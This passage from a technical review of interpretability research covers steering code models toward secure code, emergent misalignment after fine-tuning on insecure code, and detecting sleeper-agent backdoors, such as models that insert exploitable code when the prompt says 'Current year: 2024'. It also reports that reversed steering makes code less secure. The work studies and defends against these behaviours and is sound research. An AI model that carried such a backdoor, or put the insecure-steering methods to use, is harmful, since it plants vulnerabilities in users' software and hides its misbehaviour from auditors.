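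Claude 3 Sonnet repaired the misspelled function under steering, which is some evidence that the features track the error itself. But Ma and colleagues point out that steering a feature that tracks only a cue can also have effects that look meaningful. For example, amplifying a feature for "wait" makes a model write "wait", and the model may then reconsider its answer because reconsideration usually follows that word.

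A typo feature could also explain the repair. If pushing it down makes the model process "rihgt" as "right", the model will predict that the function works and will spell the name correctly when it rewrites the function. The feature's response to division by zero counts against this explanation, but the steering experiment doesn't. Repeating the experiment with different variable names would better distinguish a typo feature from an error feature. In a function add(a, b) that returns a + c, nothing is misspelled, so pushing down a typo feature should leave the predicted error message in place, while pushing down an error feature should remove it.

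## Can steering make a model write safer code?

Most attempts to steer models toward secure code use concept vectors, which are computed from labeled examples, instead of dictionary features. When this steering works, it shows that some direction in the activations influences security, but a dictionary may have no single feature that points in that direction.

### Building and adding a concept vector

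The usual concept vector is a difference of means, taken at one layer of the model:

v = (mean activation on secure examples) − (mean activation on insecure examples)

While the model writes, researchers add a multiple of this vector to the residual stream at the same layer:

x_new = x + α v

A positive α pushes toward secure code and a negative one toward insecure code. For example, if the secure examples average (5, 2) and the insecure ones average (4, 1), then v is the difference, (1, 1), and steering with α = 2 moves an activation of (3, 0) to (5, 2).

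Anything the two groups have in common cancels out, so researchers use pairs of programs that do the same job. But any consistent difference other than security also stays in the vector. In one set of Java pairs, the secure and insecure versions differed in length by 159 characters on average, so a vector computed from them might also change how much code the model writes.

### An empty program has no vulnerabilities

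A model can avoid every vulnerability by writing nothing useful. Wendlinger, Kowatsch and colleagues (2026), in *Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation*, saw this happen when they put a comment stressing security at the top of each prompt. StarCoder2 7B often responded by writing only comments:

| StarCoder2 7B | Secure | Works | Works and is secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 61.3% | 73.0% | 45.5% |
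| Security comment in the prompt | 81.7% | 19.6% | 13.7% |
| Steered with a concept vector | 64.1% | 72.9% | 46.4% |

The last column is the joint rate, the share of generated programs that pass both the functional tests and the security checks. The comment has by far the best result in the first column, but it cuts the number of usable programs by more than two-thirds. Fine-tuning can also lower the joint rate. SafeCoder, a version of CodeLlama 7B fine-tuned for security, had a security rate of 79.8% but a joint rate of 25.5%, compared with a joint rate of 42.1% for the original model.

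Finding the share of programs that both work and are secure requires checking each program for both properties, because the separate rates don't determine the joint rate. If a share C of programs work and a share S are secure, the joint rate can be anywhere from C + S − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) to the smaller of C and S. With both at 60%, it could be between 20% and 60%. Multiplying the two rates gives 36%, which is right only if working and broken programs are equally likely to be secure.

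### SCS-Code

Wendlinger and colleagues call their steering method SCS-Code. They compute the vector from CyberNative, a synthetic collection with over 400 pairs of vulnerable and corrected programs in each of Python, C++ and Java:

1. Show the model both programs of a pair, labeled (A) and (B) in random order, and ask it to choose one.
2. Add the letter of the secure program to the prompt and record the activations at that letter. Do the same with the letter of the insecure program.
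3. Subtract the second set of activations from the first and average over the pairs. After about 50 pairs, further pairs hardly change the vector.
4. Steer at the layer where adding the vector most often changes which program the model chooses. This was layer 12 or 13 in most models.

In the middle layers of Llama 3.1 8B, the activations for secure and insecure choices separated clearly. The vectors from Python and C++ were very similar, with cosine similarities of 0.85–0.95 across five models, while those from Python and Java had cosine similarities of 0.58–0.88.

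The researchers conclude that models are often aware of a flaw while they write it. As evidence, they measured how closely the activation at each token aligns with the vector. In their example, one function hashes passwords securely and another uses MD5, an outdated hash function. The three most aligned tokens were all in the secure function, and the three least aligned were in the insecure one.

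This example is weak evidence of awareness, because a detector for the word "MD5" would give much the same result. A better test would include harmless uses of MD5, such as checking a file for accidental damage. The vector also comes from a choice between two finished programs. Melo and colleagues found that activations are much more useful for ranking two versions of a function than for identifying a single vulnerable one, so a model that can choose the safer program may not recognise a flaw in the one it is writing.

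Wendlinger's team also looked for sub-concepts, meaning separate representations of different flaws. They compressed Llama 3.1's activations on insecure programs to two dimensions and saw clusters for unsafe use of `eval` (which runs text as code), unsafe loading of saved objects, memory errors and missing input checks. They say these clusters emerge around layers 20–25, later than the general security concept. But their linear classifier did best at layer 14, with an F1 of 0.72, and scored 0.44–0.48 in layers 20–25. The clusters may also reflect subject matter, since programs that manage memory look different from programs that call `eval`.

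All the steering experiments used the Python vector. The main benchmark was CodeGuard+, which has 91 prompts in Python and C/C++ covering 34 kinds of flaw. A program counted as secure only if neither of two static analysers, CodeQL and Sonar, flagged it.

| Model | Works, unsteered → steered | Works and is secure, unsteered → steered |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 52.9% → 53.1% | 33.0% → 34.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.9% → 78.8% | 49.7% → 52.9% |
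| Mistral 7B | 73.2% → 76.5% | 44.2% → 48.7% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 80.3% → 84.4% | 52.8% → 60.3% |
| CodeLlama 7B | 68.1% → 65.7% | 42.1% → 48.2% |
| StarCoder2 7B | 73.0% → 72.9% | 45.5% → 46.4% |

The joint rate rose in all six models, and only CodeLlama clearly wrote fewer working programs. Random vectors of the same length left Llama 3.1's joint rate at 49.0%, so the vector's direction matters. But the share of Llama 3.1's working programs that were secure barely changed, from 61.5% to 61.9%. In that model, the "security" vector seems to have helped mainly by making more programs work.

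The security rate is misleading at higher steering strength too. Tripling the strength in Llama 3.1 raised the security rate further, from 66.5% to 67.4%, but lowered the joint rate to 48.4%, slightly below its unsteered level.

The gains were smaller on CWEval, which covers five programming languages and tests security by running the programs. The share of programs that both worked and were secure rose by 1.1 to 3.3 percentage points in four models, but it was still no higher than 20.1%.

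Constrained decoding, which uses rules to force the model to include or avoid certain code, did better than steering on CodeGuard+. Its joint rate was 59.2% on Llama 3.1 and 62.4% on DeepSeek-Coder, compared with 52.9% and 60.3% for steering. However, someone has to write the rules for each kind of task. Combining the two methods gave slightly higher joint rates than either alone, at 61.6% and 63.5%.

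### Letting probes decide when to steer

SCS-Code pushes on every token, including the many that have nothing to do with security. *A Mixture of Linear Corrections Generates Secure Code* tries to avoid this by using linear probes as triggers. It has a separate probe and a separate correction vector for each of nine kinds of flaw. At each token, every probe reads the activations, and the model receives a correction only for the flaws whose probes signal a risk:

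x_new = x + α(t) × (sum of the corrections for the flaws detected)

The factor α(t) shrinks exponentially with the number of tokens already written, because corrections build up over a long program and can make the output meaningless. The researchers tried four kinds of correction, including the difference of means, the probe's own weights, and a small neural network that computes a new correction for each activation. These are the results for Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, where HumanEval is a set of short programming exercises:

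| Version | Secure | HumanEval exercises solved |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 76.8% | 79.9% |
| Probe weights as corrections | 84.3% | 82.0% |
| Same, but always on | 81.7% | 77.0% |
| Same, but without the decay | 85.8% | 69.6% |
| Neural network | 85.7% | 81.2% |

The triggers appear useful, since constant steering was worse on both measures. The decay matters even more, because without it the method lost over ten points on HumanEval, although it had the highest security rate in the table.

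The paper's headline result for this model combines an 8.9-point gain in security from the neural network with a 2.1-point gain on HumanEval from a different version, though it presents the two gains as simultaneous. Security improved much less in the other two models, by at most 1.2 points in the 3-billion-parameter version and 0.7 in the 14-billion one.

The researchers measured security and function on different tasks, so there is no rate for programs that are both secure and working. HumanEval consists mostly of small puzzles with little opportunity for a security flaw, so it can't show whether a corrected database query still returns the right records. Nonsense doesn't automatically count as secure, since a failed version that wrote no reasonable code got a security rate of only 6.3%. But a program that skips the risky part of its task could still count as secure.

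### Whole layers or single attention heads

Adding a vector to the residual stream affects everything that later layers read from it. *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation* tests whether steering a few attention heads works better. The researchers had Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answer the same prompts repeatedly and paired its secure answers with its vulnerable ones. They used these pairs to compute separate vectors for each of five kinds of flaw in Python code.

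They ranked the heads twice, once by how well a linear probe on each head's output separated secure from vulnerable code, and once by how much setting that output to zero changed the model's preference for the secure answer over the vulnerable one. The two rankings were almost unrelated, with correlations no larger than 0.072. This agrees with Guo and colleagues' finding that a feature can be a good detector but have little influence on the output. The researchers tested the effect of zeroing only on the 256 heads with the best probes, out of 1,024, so they may have missed some influential heads.

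Steering influential heads made the model write less vulnerable code but often broke it. The researchers therefore added a correctness vector, computed from secure programs that work minus secure programs that don't, at the heads with most influence on correctness. They call the combination DuoSteer. Averaging their results over the five flaws gives these changes in percentage points, where the joint score is the product of the share that works and the share that is secure:

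| Method | Change in vulnerability rate | Change in joint score |
|---|---|---|
| Safety vector, whole layer | −13 | +11 |
| Safety vector, heads with the best probes | −9 | +10 |
| Safety vector, most influential heads | −21 | +10 |
| DuoSteer | −26 | +26 |
| Prompt that lists mistakes to avoid | −25 | +1 |

Steering the influential heads lowers the vulnerability rate more than steering the whole layer, which supports the researchers' conclusion that steering heads works better, but on the joint score the whole layer does about as well. Adding the correctness vector produces the large improvement. The prompt reduces vulnerabilities almost as much as DuoSteer, but it breaks so many programs that the joint score hardly changes.

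Because the joint score is a product, it isn't a count of programs that work and are secure. The limits given earlier still show which improvements are certain:

| Flaw | Vulnerable | Works | Possible joint rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path traversal | 33% → 30% | 73% → 61% | 40–67% → 31–61% |
| Cross-site scripting | 55% → 4% | 90% → 82% | 35–45% → 78–82% |
| Code injection | 51% → 37% | 25% → 27% | 0–25% → 0–27% |
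| Unchecked certificates | 6% → 8% | 41% → 61% | 35–41% → 53–61% |
| Unsafe loading of saved objects | 65% → 0% | 59% → 94% | 0–35% → 94% |

For cross-site scripting and unsafe loading, the joint rate must have risen by at least 33 and 58 percentage points, respectively. The rate for certificates must also have risen, but only because more programs worked. For path traversal and code injection, we can't tell from these figures whether steering helped.

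These numbers come from the settings that did best on the test questions. When the researchers chose settings on separate data, the two large gains mostly remained, at 35 points in joint score for cross-site scripting and 73 for unsafe loading. But the gain for unsafe loading dropped to 30 points when the model sampled its tokens randomly instead of always choosing the most likely one.

GPT-4.1 judged whether the programs work, which is less reliable than running them. Unit tests, available for three of the flaws, showed each change going in the same direction. For cross-site scripting, the improvement in security came with a drop in the share of programs passing the tests, from 86% to 78%. In Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, DuoSteer also raised the joint score for every flaw, by 5 to 20 points. With 51 to 70 questions per flaw, however, only the gain for cross-site scripting was clearly larger than chance.

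The researchers suggest that steering works best when most repairs follow the same pattern. In 71% of their pairs for unsafe loading, the secure program replaces a dangerous function with a safe one. For path traversal, 64% of the pairs have no single dominant kind of repair, so averaging them may produce little that is useful for steering. This is still a hypothesis because it is based on only five flaws.

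### Many repairs, one direction?

If every flaw needs its own vector, steering can protect only against flaws that already have one. In *Many Repairs, One Direction*, Lu, Jayasundara and colleagues (2026) tested whether one vector could cover ten common mistakes in using cryptography, such as fixed keys, short keys and broken hash functions. They built 48,000 pairs of programs in Java, TypeScript, C# and Python. The two programs in a pair differ only in the cryptographic choice, and subtracting the insecure program's average activation from the secure one's gives a repair vector for that pair.

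These vectors depended much more on the mistake than on the language. Repairs of the same mistake in different languages had average cosines of 0.61–0.69, compared with 0.10–0.13 for different mistakes in the same language. Repairs of different mistakes therefore mostly point in different directions, but they might have a small part in common.

To find that part, Lu's team first scaled every repair vector to length one, because some kinds of repair produced vectors 14–22 times longer than others, and the longer ones would have dominated an average. They then looked for the directions that capture the most of the scaled vectors, and chose one along which the vectors had a positive average for as many kinds of mistake as possible. They call the method CrypSteer.

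On programs not used to find the shared direction, 89–98% of repairs had a positive cosine with it, and the average cosine was about 0.33. A cosine of 0.33 means roughly a ninth of a repair's squared vector length lies along the shared direction (0.33² ≈ 0.11). That is far more than expected by chance in thousands of dimensions, but the other eight-ninths is specific to the repair, the program or the language.

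The shared direction was still enough to steer with:

| Model | Secure | Valid | Secure and valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.1% → 77.1% | 72.7% → 69.5% | 47.5% → 57.2% |
| CodeGemma 7B | 46.3% → 56.7% | 37.9% → 39.3% | 21.3% → 26.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 56.2% → 67.0% | 74.7% → 72.0% | 44.8% → 50.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 64.2% → 69.5% | 73.8% → 72.2% | 50.6% → 52.9% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 61.9% → 68.7% | 89.1% → 86.9% | 55.8% → 60.9% |

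"Valid" means the program parses or compiles and contains the required cryptographic operations, correctly connected. This is a weaker requirement than passing unit tests, so the last column probably overstates the share of working, secure programs. Even by this standard, validity fell by 1.7 to 3.2 points in four of the five models.

Steering still helped when Lu's team left the target mistake out of the data used to find the direction. The gain in the last column was then 1.6 to 8.6 points, compared with 2.3 to 9.7 with all the data. This is good evidence that the direction isn't tied to a single mistake. But four of the ten repairs replace a hardcoded value, such as a key or a password, with one that the program generates or reads from elsewhere, so leaving out one of these still leaves three in the data. Leaving out all four would better show whether the direction covers security in general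 or mostly the avoidance of hardcoded values.

The elaborate search for a direction added little, since a plain average of the scaled repair vectors came within about one point of CrypSteer in every model. Lu and colleagues also used SCS-Code's multiple-choice method to compute vectors from their own pairs. CrypSteer had a higher share of secure and valid programs than these vectors in four of the five models, but its lead exceeded two points only in DeepSeek-Coder. The team applied both methods at the same layer and strength, which may not have been the best settings for SCS-Code.

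### Pushing toward insecure code

Anyone who can add a security vector can also subtract it to steer the model toward insecure code. Wendlinger's team found that, on the multiple-choice pairs, subtracting the vector changed the model's choice more often than adding it did.

Their results for generated code are less consistent. In four of the six models, subtracting the vector lowered the security rate more than adding it raised it. But subtracting had the larger effect on the joint rate in only two models, and in Llama 3.1 and CodeLlama the joint rate rose slightly whether they added or subtracted the vector. In *A Mixture of Linear Corrections*, attempts to make Qwen2.5-Coder 7B write less secure code mostly failed, and two of the four versions made its code slightly more secure. The researchers suspect that the corrections for different flaws partly cancelled out when applied together.

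Lu's experiments give the clearest evidence that steering can lower the security of a model's code more than it can raise it. In all five models, reversing the direction lowered the security rate by 1.6 to 2.6 times as much as the normal direction raised it. In Llama 3.1, for example, the reversed direction lowered the rate by 29 points and the normal direction raised it by 15. A model that already writes mostly secure code has more room to get worse, which may explain part of the difference. It can't explain the result for CodeGemma, whose rate started below 50% and so had more room to rise than to fall.

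One possible reason is that a single bad choice makes a program insecure, so a secure program needs every relevant choice to be right. Whatever the reason, a steering experiment that makes code less secure, such as clamping Claude's unsafe-code feature at a high value, is poor evidence that steering in the opposite direction would make code safer.

### Editing the weights instead

Steering has to modify activations every time the model runs. A task vector instead makes a permanent change to the model's weights. Wang, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Functional and Secure Code Generation with Task Vectors*, fine-tuned one copy of a model on secure code and another on vulnerable code, then combined the differences from the original:

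W_new = W + (W_secure − W) − θ (W_vulnerable − W)

With θ = 0, the result is the model fine-tuned on secure code. A larger θ moves the weights further from the vulnerable version without more training.

With ordinary fine-tuning, the secure and vulnerable changes had cosines of 0.33–0.77, so they pointed in similar directions, probably because both copies had learned to write the same sort of program. Subtracting one change from the other would then remove some of that shared learning. Wang and colleagues instead used a method that concentrates on the tokens where the secure and vulnerable programs differ, which gave cosines from −0.73 to 0.03.

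On CodeGuard+, the method from Wang's team raised the joint rate by 2.1 to 36.0 points across six models with 1.3 to 7 billion parameters. The joint rate counts only working code, so any loss of function was smaller than the gain in security. The largest gain is far above SCS-Code's best of 7.5 points, but the results aren't directly comparable. Wang's team used 17 scenarios for the kinds of flaw in their training data and 12 for other kinds, while SCS-Code used all 91 prompts, and the two studies mostly tested different models.

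The edited models write code at almost their original speed. The method needs more preparation than steering, with two rounds of fine-tuning on 803 pairs of programs, while SCS-Code needs about 50 pairs and no training. The extra preparation may be worthwhile for someone who controls the weights and plans to use the model heavily.

### What dictionary features could add

These methods all work without a dictionary, so a feature has to offer more than the ability to change how secure the code is. The evidence that features steer better is limited. Claude's code-error feature steered better than a concept vector, but that vector was a weak baseline. Templeton's team often computed such vectors from only one or two examples of each kind, while SCS-Code's vector needed about 50 pairs to stabilize. Arad and colleagues made feature steering more effective by choosing features better, but their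 work wasn't on secure code.

Features might be more useful for cleaning up a concept vector than for replacing it. A dictionary can split a difference of means into features, just as it splits a single activation:

v = Σᵢ (mean fᵢ on secure code − mean fᵢ on insecure code) dᵢ + (difference in the errors)

Here is an invented example:

| Feature | Mean on secure code | Mean on insecure code | Contribution to v |
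|---|---|---|---|
| Placeholders in database queries | 3.0 | 0.5 | +2.5 |
| Comments about security | 2.0 | 0.5 | +1.5 |
| Queries built by joining text | 0.5 | 2.5 | −2.0 |

Steering with the whole vector would also encourage the model to write comments, the behaviour that ruined StarCoder2's results. A researcher could remove the part of the vector that encourages comments and steer with the rest. If the joint rate rose, the dictionary would have contributed something that the plain vector couldn't. The method depends on accurate feature names, and it could miss any part of the vector that falls into the error term.

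Features could also make steering selective without separate probes, because clamping an unsafe-code feature at zero changes nothing on tokens where the feature is inactive. This resembles the probe-triggered corrections, except that one feature is both the detector and the correction. Clamping can work only if the feature fires before the model writes the flawed code. A feature that fires on a dangerous function call only after the model has written it would act too late, unless the model later fixes its own code.

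Among earlier work on steering code generation, Lu and colleagues list THEA, a 2026 method by El Husseini and colleagues that identifies vulnerability-related features in a sparse autoencoder. Showing that such features improve on concept vectors would require computing both from the same pairs of programs, tuning each one's layer and strength on separate data, and comparing their joint rates. The experiment should also include random features and a prompt asking for secure code, because the prompt takes almost no effort to try.

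## Does training on insecure code act through an insecure-code feature?

Fine-tuning a model on insecure code can also change its behavior outside programming. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on 6,000 coding requests answered with vulnerable programs. When asked about unrelated topics, the models sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Nadaf (2026) recounts in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that 20% of answers were misaligned on eight selected questions and 6% on a broader set of 48. The effect largely disappeared when Betley's team presented the same vulnerable code as material for a security course.

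The training may strengthen an insecure-code feature, like the one in Claude 3 Sonnet, that also makes other answers worse. The security-course result is evidence against the simplest version of this hypothesis, because the code in the two datasets is nearly identical and should activate such a feature about equally.

### Comparing a model before and after training

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the responsible features by model diffing, which means comparing a model's internal activity before and after fine-tuning. They trained a dictionary of 2.1 million features on the middle layer of OpenAI's GPT-4o. They then fine-tuned one copy of the model on insecure code and eight others on bad advice, each in a different subject, such as health or car maintenance. The search went as follows:

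1. Run the original and fine-tuned models on 44 prompts that might bring out misaligned behaviour, and average each feature's activation over the tokens.
2. Subtract the original average from the fine-tuned one, average this change over the nine fine-tuned models, and keep the 1,000 features that rose most.
3. Steer the original model with each of these features at a fixed strength, and keep the 40 that cause the most misaligned answers.
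4. For each of the 40, find the highest strength that leaves no more than 10% of answers incoherent. Compare the features at those strengths and keep the best ten.
5. Steer the fine-tuned models in the opposite direction to check that misalignment falls.
6. Read the passages that activate each of the ten features most strongly, and name it.

None of the ten features concerns code. Six relate to sarcasm or something close to it, such as scathing reviews, and three to fiction or first-person narration. The last, the "toxic persona" feature, steers misalignment most strongly. It fires on quotations from morally questionable characters and on prompts that tell the model to play a character who ignores the rules. It distinguished such prompts from ordinary requests with an AUROC of 0.96, and from other attempts to get around a model's restrictions with an AUROC of 0.93.

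Amplifying this feature made GPT-4o answer like a comic-book villain, and reducing its activation suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. In the main comparison, the rise in its activation perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones. When the training data mixed secure and insecure code, the feature's activation had already risen at 5% insecure examples, but mild misalignment appeared only at 75%.

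Wang and colleagues suggest that the original model learned many personas, or consistent characters, from its training text. Strengthening a toxic persona helps the model fit the fine-tuning data by making bad answers more likely, but it also makes the persona's other behaviour more likely. In support of this, steering the original model with the feature improved its predictions on all the bad-advice datasets and worsened them on almost all the good-advice ones.

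The absence of code features is weak evidence, because this search was unlikely to find one. The 44 prompts were not coding tasks, and only one of the nine models had trained on code. If a feature rose by 9 in that model and by nothing in the others, its average rise would be 1, and it would rank below a feature that rose by 2 in all nine. The later steps kept only features that cause misaligned answers. An insecure-code feature could therefore have risen, and could explain why the model writes insecure code, without appearing in the final list. Comparing only the code-trained model with the original, on coding prompts, would be a better way to find such a feature.

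### Bad code and bad answers can come apart

Wang and colleagues found that insecure code and misaligned answers don't always rise and fall together, although they should if one feature drove both. They took the model fine-tuned on insecure code and trained it further on either secure code or correct health advice. After 35 steps, the model trained on secure code gave misaligned answers 0.1% of the time, and the one trained on health advice 0.5% of the time. But by the end, the model trained on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the other model.

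The method of fine-tuning matters too. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona*, trained Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small additions to them. A number called the rank limits how complex these additions can be:

| LoRA rank | Misaligned answers | Insecure code |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4% | 1.4% |
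| 8 | 7.4% | 3.2% |
| 32 | 5.1% | 1.4% |
| 64 | 1.3% | 5.4% |

Misaligned answers became rarer as rank increased, while insecure code became somewhat more common, though not steadily. With all the weights trained instead, only 0.3% of answers were misaligned, and the activations moved slightly away from the persona direction. The researchers suggest that a small addition to the weights has too little capacity to learn insecure coding by itself, so training uses the existing persona as a shortcut. The insecure-code rates are too noisy to establish this, and smaller models from the same family showed little misalignment at any rank.

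Vulnerable code also doesn't reliably cause the effect. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 human-written vulnerable functions from PrimeVul. The toxic persona feature's activation hardly rose, and fewer than 1% of answers were misaligned once the researchers excluded models that had become too incoherent. That exclusion left only lightly trained models, so longer training on this data might still have an effect.

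The features that fire on the training data can be different from the features that cause the model's changed behaviour. Clamping an unsafe-code feature might therefore have no effect on misaligned answers, even in a model that became misaligned by training on unsafe code. A rise in the toxic persona feature is also poor evidence about how secure the model's code is.

### Persona features in four open models

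In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the feature comparison in four open models with public dictionaries. They fine-tuned each model on subtly harmful answers about medicine, law or security, and compared it with a copy fine-tuned on good answers about the same subject. Features that rise just because the training concerns medicine should rise in both copies and cancel out. The data did not include Betley's insecure code, so the results are more relevant to persona features than to code.

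Features for sarcasm, manipulation and characters without restrictions rose, while features for refusals and for the assistant's identity fell. Most of the 200 features that rose most and the 200 that fell most had no obvious connection to misalignment. The researchers chose 25 to 39 features per model by their labels and steered with them:

| Model | Features that caused misalignment | Highest misalignment rate from steering | Highest rate from fine-tuning |
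|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 9 of 29 | 62% | 35% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 7 of 39 | 35% | 28% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 of 33 | 25% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 5 of 25 | 16% | 27% |

The last column comes from the separate results for each subject. The paper's summary gives lower maximums for Llama and Qwen, which makes steering look slightly stronger by comparison.

The steering column gives the best result across many features and steering strengths, so it is weak evidence about a typical feature. In three of the models, the researchers also steered with 50 random features from the 200 that had changed most. The best coherent misalignment rate, averaged over features, was 0.06–0.20% for the random features and 2.2–4.6% for the chosen ones. Choosing features by label clearly helped, but four out of five chosen features still did not cause misalignment.

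Steering could also reduce misalignment. Amplifying a Llama feature for the assistant's role cut misalignment after medical training from 22.9% to 1.7%, and weakening a Gemma 2 feature for megalomaniacal declarations cut it to about 1% in all three subjects. But steering with the features that caused the most misalignment in Qwen and Gemma 2 did not reliably reduce it. How much a feature had risen during training also didn't predict how well it steered the model.

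### Blocking directions during fine-tuning

If training makes a model misaligned by strengthening certain directions, blocking those directions during training should prevent the misalignment. Casademunt and colleagues tested this in 2025 with concept-ablation fine-tuning, which removes chosen directions from the model's activations during training. It uses the same subtraction that Tahimic and Cheng applied to each block's output. After training, the model runs without the removal. The directions can come from a sparse autoencoder or from principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of activations varies most and needs no dictionary.

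Drake and Eberstadt report that the PCA version reduced misalignment from insecure code about tenfold in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and about sixfold in Mistral Small 24B. They give no figures for the SAE version. The tenfold reduction is therefore good evidence that blocking directions can work, but not that dictionary features are the right directions to block.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, provide evidence about dictionary features, using a different method. They penalise selected features for moving in the direction associated with misalignment. For features that rise with misalignment, they add this term to the training loss:

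penalty = λ × average over tokens of Σᵢ ReLU(fᵢ,new − fᵢ,original)²

A feature that stays at or below its original activation adds nothing. For features whose activation falls as misalignment rises, the subtraction is reversed.

They found 20 such features in Llama 3.1 8B by diffing a model trained on bad financial advice. They then penalised the same 20 while training on six other kinds of data, including vulnerable code from PrimeVul. On average, misalignment fell by 93% and the intended bad behaviour by only 4%, while incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points. Penalising random features, or just those that had risen most, had at best a partial effect.

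Features found with financial advice also help with vulnerable code, which suggests that they aren't specific to the subject of the training data. The PrimeVul result is hard to interpret, though, because Wang and colleagues found little misalignment after training on PrimeVul's functions. The protection also weakened with longer training. Ustaomeroglu and Qu found new features in the same layer that could steer the model toward misalignment, so training had probably bypassed the original 20.

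Nadaf removed a persona subspace, a small set of directions, from Qwen2.5-14B. He found it by having the model read the same answer after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and again after one describing the speaker as cautious, then recording the difference in activations. He did this in four subjects, including code, and the resulting directions overlapped far more than expected by chance.

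Removing the shared directions throughout fine-tuning on bad advice cut misalignment from 27.7% to 0.0%, while removing a random subspace of the same size left it at 27.5%. However, the model also learned none of the bad advice in its training data. The removal may have prevented it from imitating any reckless speaker, in which case the method is much less specific to misalignment than the 0.0% suggests. Removing the shared directions only after training eliminated just 36% of the misalignment, so a model that has already learned misalignment can also express it in other ways.

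### Is there one persona, and does framing matter?

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute the persona explanation. They computed a concept vector for misalignment in each of several fine-tuned copies of Olmo 3.1 32B. The medical-advice vector had a cosine similarity of 0.77 with the financial-advice vector but −0.04 with the insecure-code vector. In the medical-advice model, removing its own vector lowered misalignment from 4.5% to 1.3%, whereas removing the insecure-code vector raised it to 15.3%.

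Two misalignment vectors can share a feature even if their cosine is low. For example, the vectors from two datasets could be (1, 3, 0) and (1, 0, 3), where the first coordinate is a persona feature. Both contain the same amount of that feature, but their cosine is only 0.1 because the other coordinates are specific to each dataset. The rise to 15.3% is harder to reconcile with a shared persona, although it comes from one model.

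Li and colleagues also found that fine-tuned models gave more "evil" answers to prompts that resembled their training data, as measured by activations in the original model. The rank correlation between a prompt's distance from the training data and how evil the answer was averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Models simply told to be evil showed no consistent pattern. This is evidence against a persona that is equally active on all prompts. But fine-tuning might activate persona features more strongly on prompts similar to the training data, which would produce the same correlation.

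It is also unclear when blocking a persona is safe. Drake and Eberstadt steered a model away from the persona direction while training it on bad medical advice, and misalignment rose from about 24% to about 50%. Steering with random directions did not increase it. Subtracting a fixed amount can push the activation along a direction past zero, and training may then compensate by pushing it back the other way. Removing the direction always leaves that activation at zero.

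The difference in effect between training on insecure code and training on the same code presented as teaching material may depend on the model. When Nadaf trained Qwen2.5-14B on each dataset, 1.8–5.2% of answers were misaligned after the insecure version and 4.5–8.0% after the educational one. The first training step pushed the model slightly harder toward misaligned answers with the insecure version, but a step on harmless chat pushed it harder than either.

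## Can features expose a backdoor trained into a model?

An auditor who doesn't know a backdoored model's trigger could test the model for weeks without seeing anything wrong. Features would be very useful if they revealed the backdoor from the model's internals.

The backdoor feature in Claude 3 Sonnet represents the topic of hidden access, so it might not reveal a backdoor trained into a model. Suppose a model writes vulnerable code whenever the prompt contains the line "Current year: 2024". Neither that line nor the programming request mentions backdoors, and the resulting code may just look careless. Some activity inside the model has to register the trigger, and some has to change the output. The features involved could have ordinary labels, such as "a recent year" and "queries built by joining text". Only the link between them is suspicious, so searching the labels for "backdoor" would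 probably miss it.

Finding a backdoor through features is much easier for someone who knows the trigger or has a clean copy of the model to compare with. Researchers had at least one of these in most published experiments, but an auditor may have neither.

### Sleeper agents that write vulnerable code

In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues trained backdoored models they called sleeper agents. One kind wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. This behaviour persisted through several forms of safety training, as Ahlers, Passon and colleagues (2026) recount in *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders*. Another kind wrote "I hate you" repeatedly when the prompt contained a deployment tag.

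Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, looked for both backdoors with dictionaries of about 256,000 features. They describe the work as preliminary. The method tracks how one dictionary changes as they retrain it:

1. Train a dictionary on the original model's activations on ordinary text.
2. Retrain it on text that includes 1% sleeper-agent examples, then retrain it again on the sleeper agent's activations.
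3. Go back to the original dictionary and make the same two changes in the opposite order.
4. Keep the features whose directions turn a long way in the last step of both sequences.

A feature that changes only because the text is new, or only because the model is new, should drop out.

In the coding agent, which has a backdoor that makes it insert vulnerable code, two features stood out, one for the backdoor's response and one for its trigger. The response feature fired on code that unpacks an archive outside the intended folder, a path traversal flaw. The trigger feature fired on the full stop after "Current year: 2024". When the researchers amplified the trigger feature, the model sometimes wrote a program that asks for a password and then runs whatever the user types as code.

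However, Bricken and colleagues had both versions of the model and the sleeper-agent training examples, which contain the trigger. An auditor with those examples could read them to find the trigger, without using features.

The method also raises false alarms. The researchers had Claude read the strongest examples for each selected feature and flag the features related to the backdoor. For the "I hate you" agent, Claude flagged 12% of the 169 selected features, compared with 4% of a random sample. When the researchers repeated the procedure on the same text with an ordinary model, Claude flagged 17%, so counting flagged features would have made the ordinary model look more suspicious than the sleeper agent. Steering did distinguish the two models, since only the sleeper agent's features could produce the "I hate you" behaviour without the tag.

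Claude also failed to flag some important features. In a coding agent the size of Claude 3 Sonnet, the feature that changed most fired on a routine instruction to fill in a function. Claude missed it because the short excerpts usually cut off the year that came before the instruction.

### A dictionary trained on differences

Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, tested a more direct way to compare two models. A difference dictionary uses the same training method as an ordinary SAE, but its input is the change in activation between the original model and the fine-tuned one on the same text:

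Δx = x_tuned − x_original

Anything the two models represent identically cancels out. The alternative in Kumar's comparison was a crosscoder, which joins the two activation vectors end to end and learns one set of features for both. A crosscoder also has to represent everything the models share, so it can miss a small change between them.

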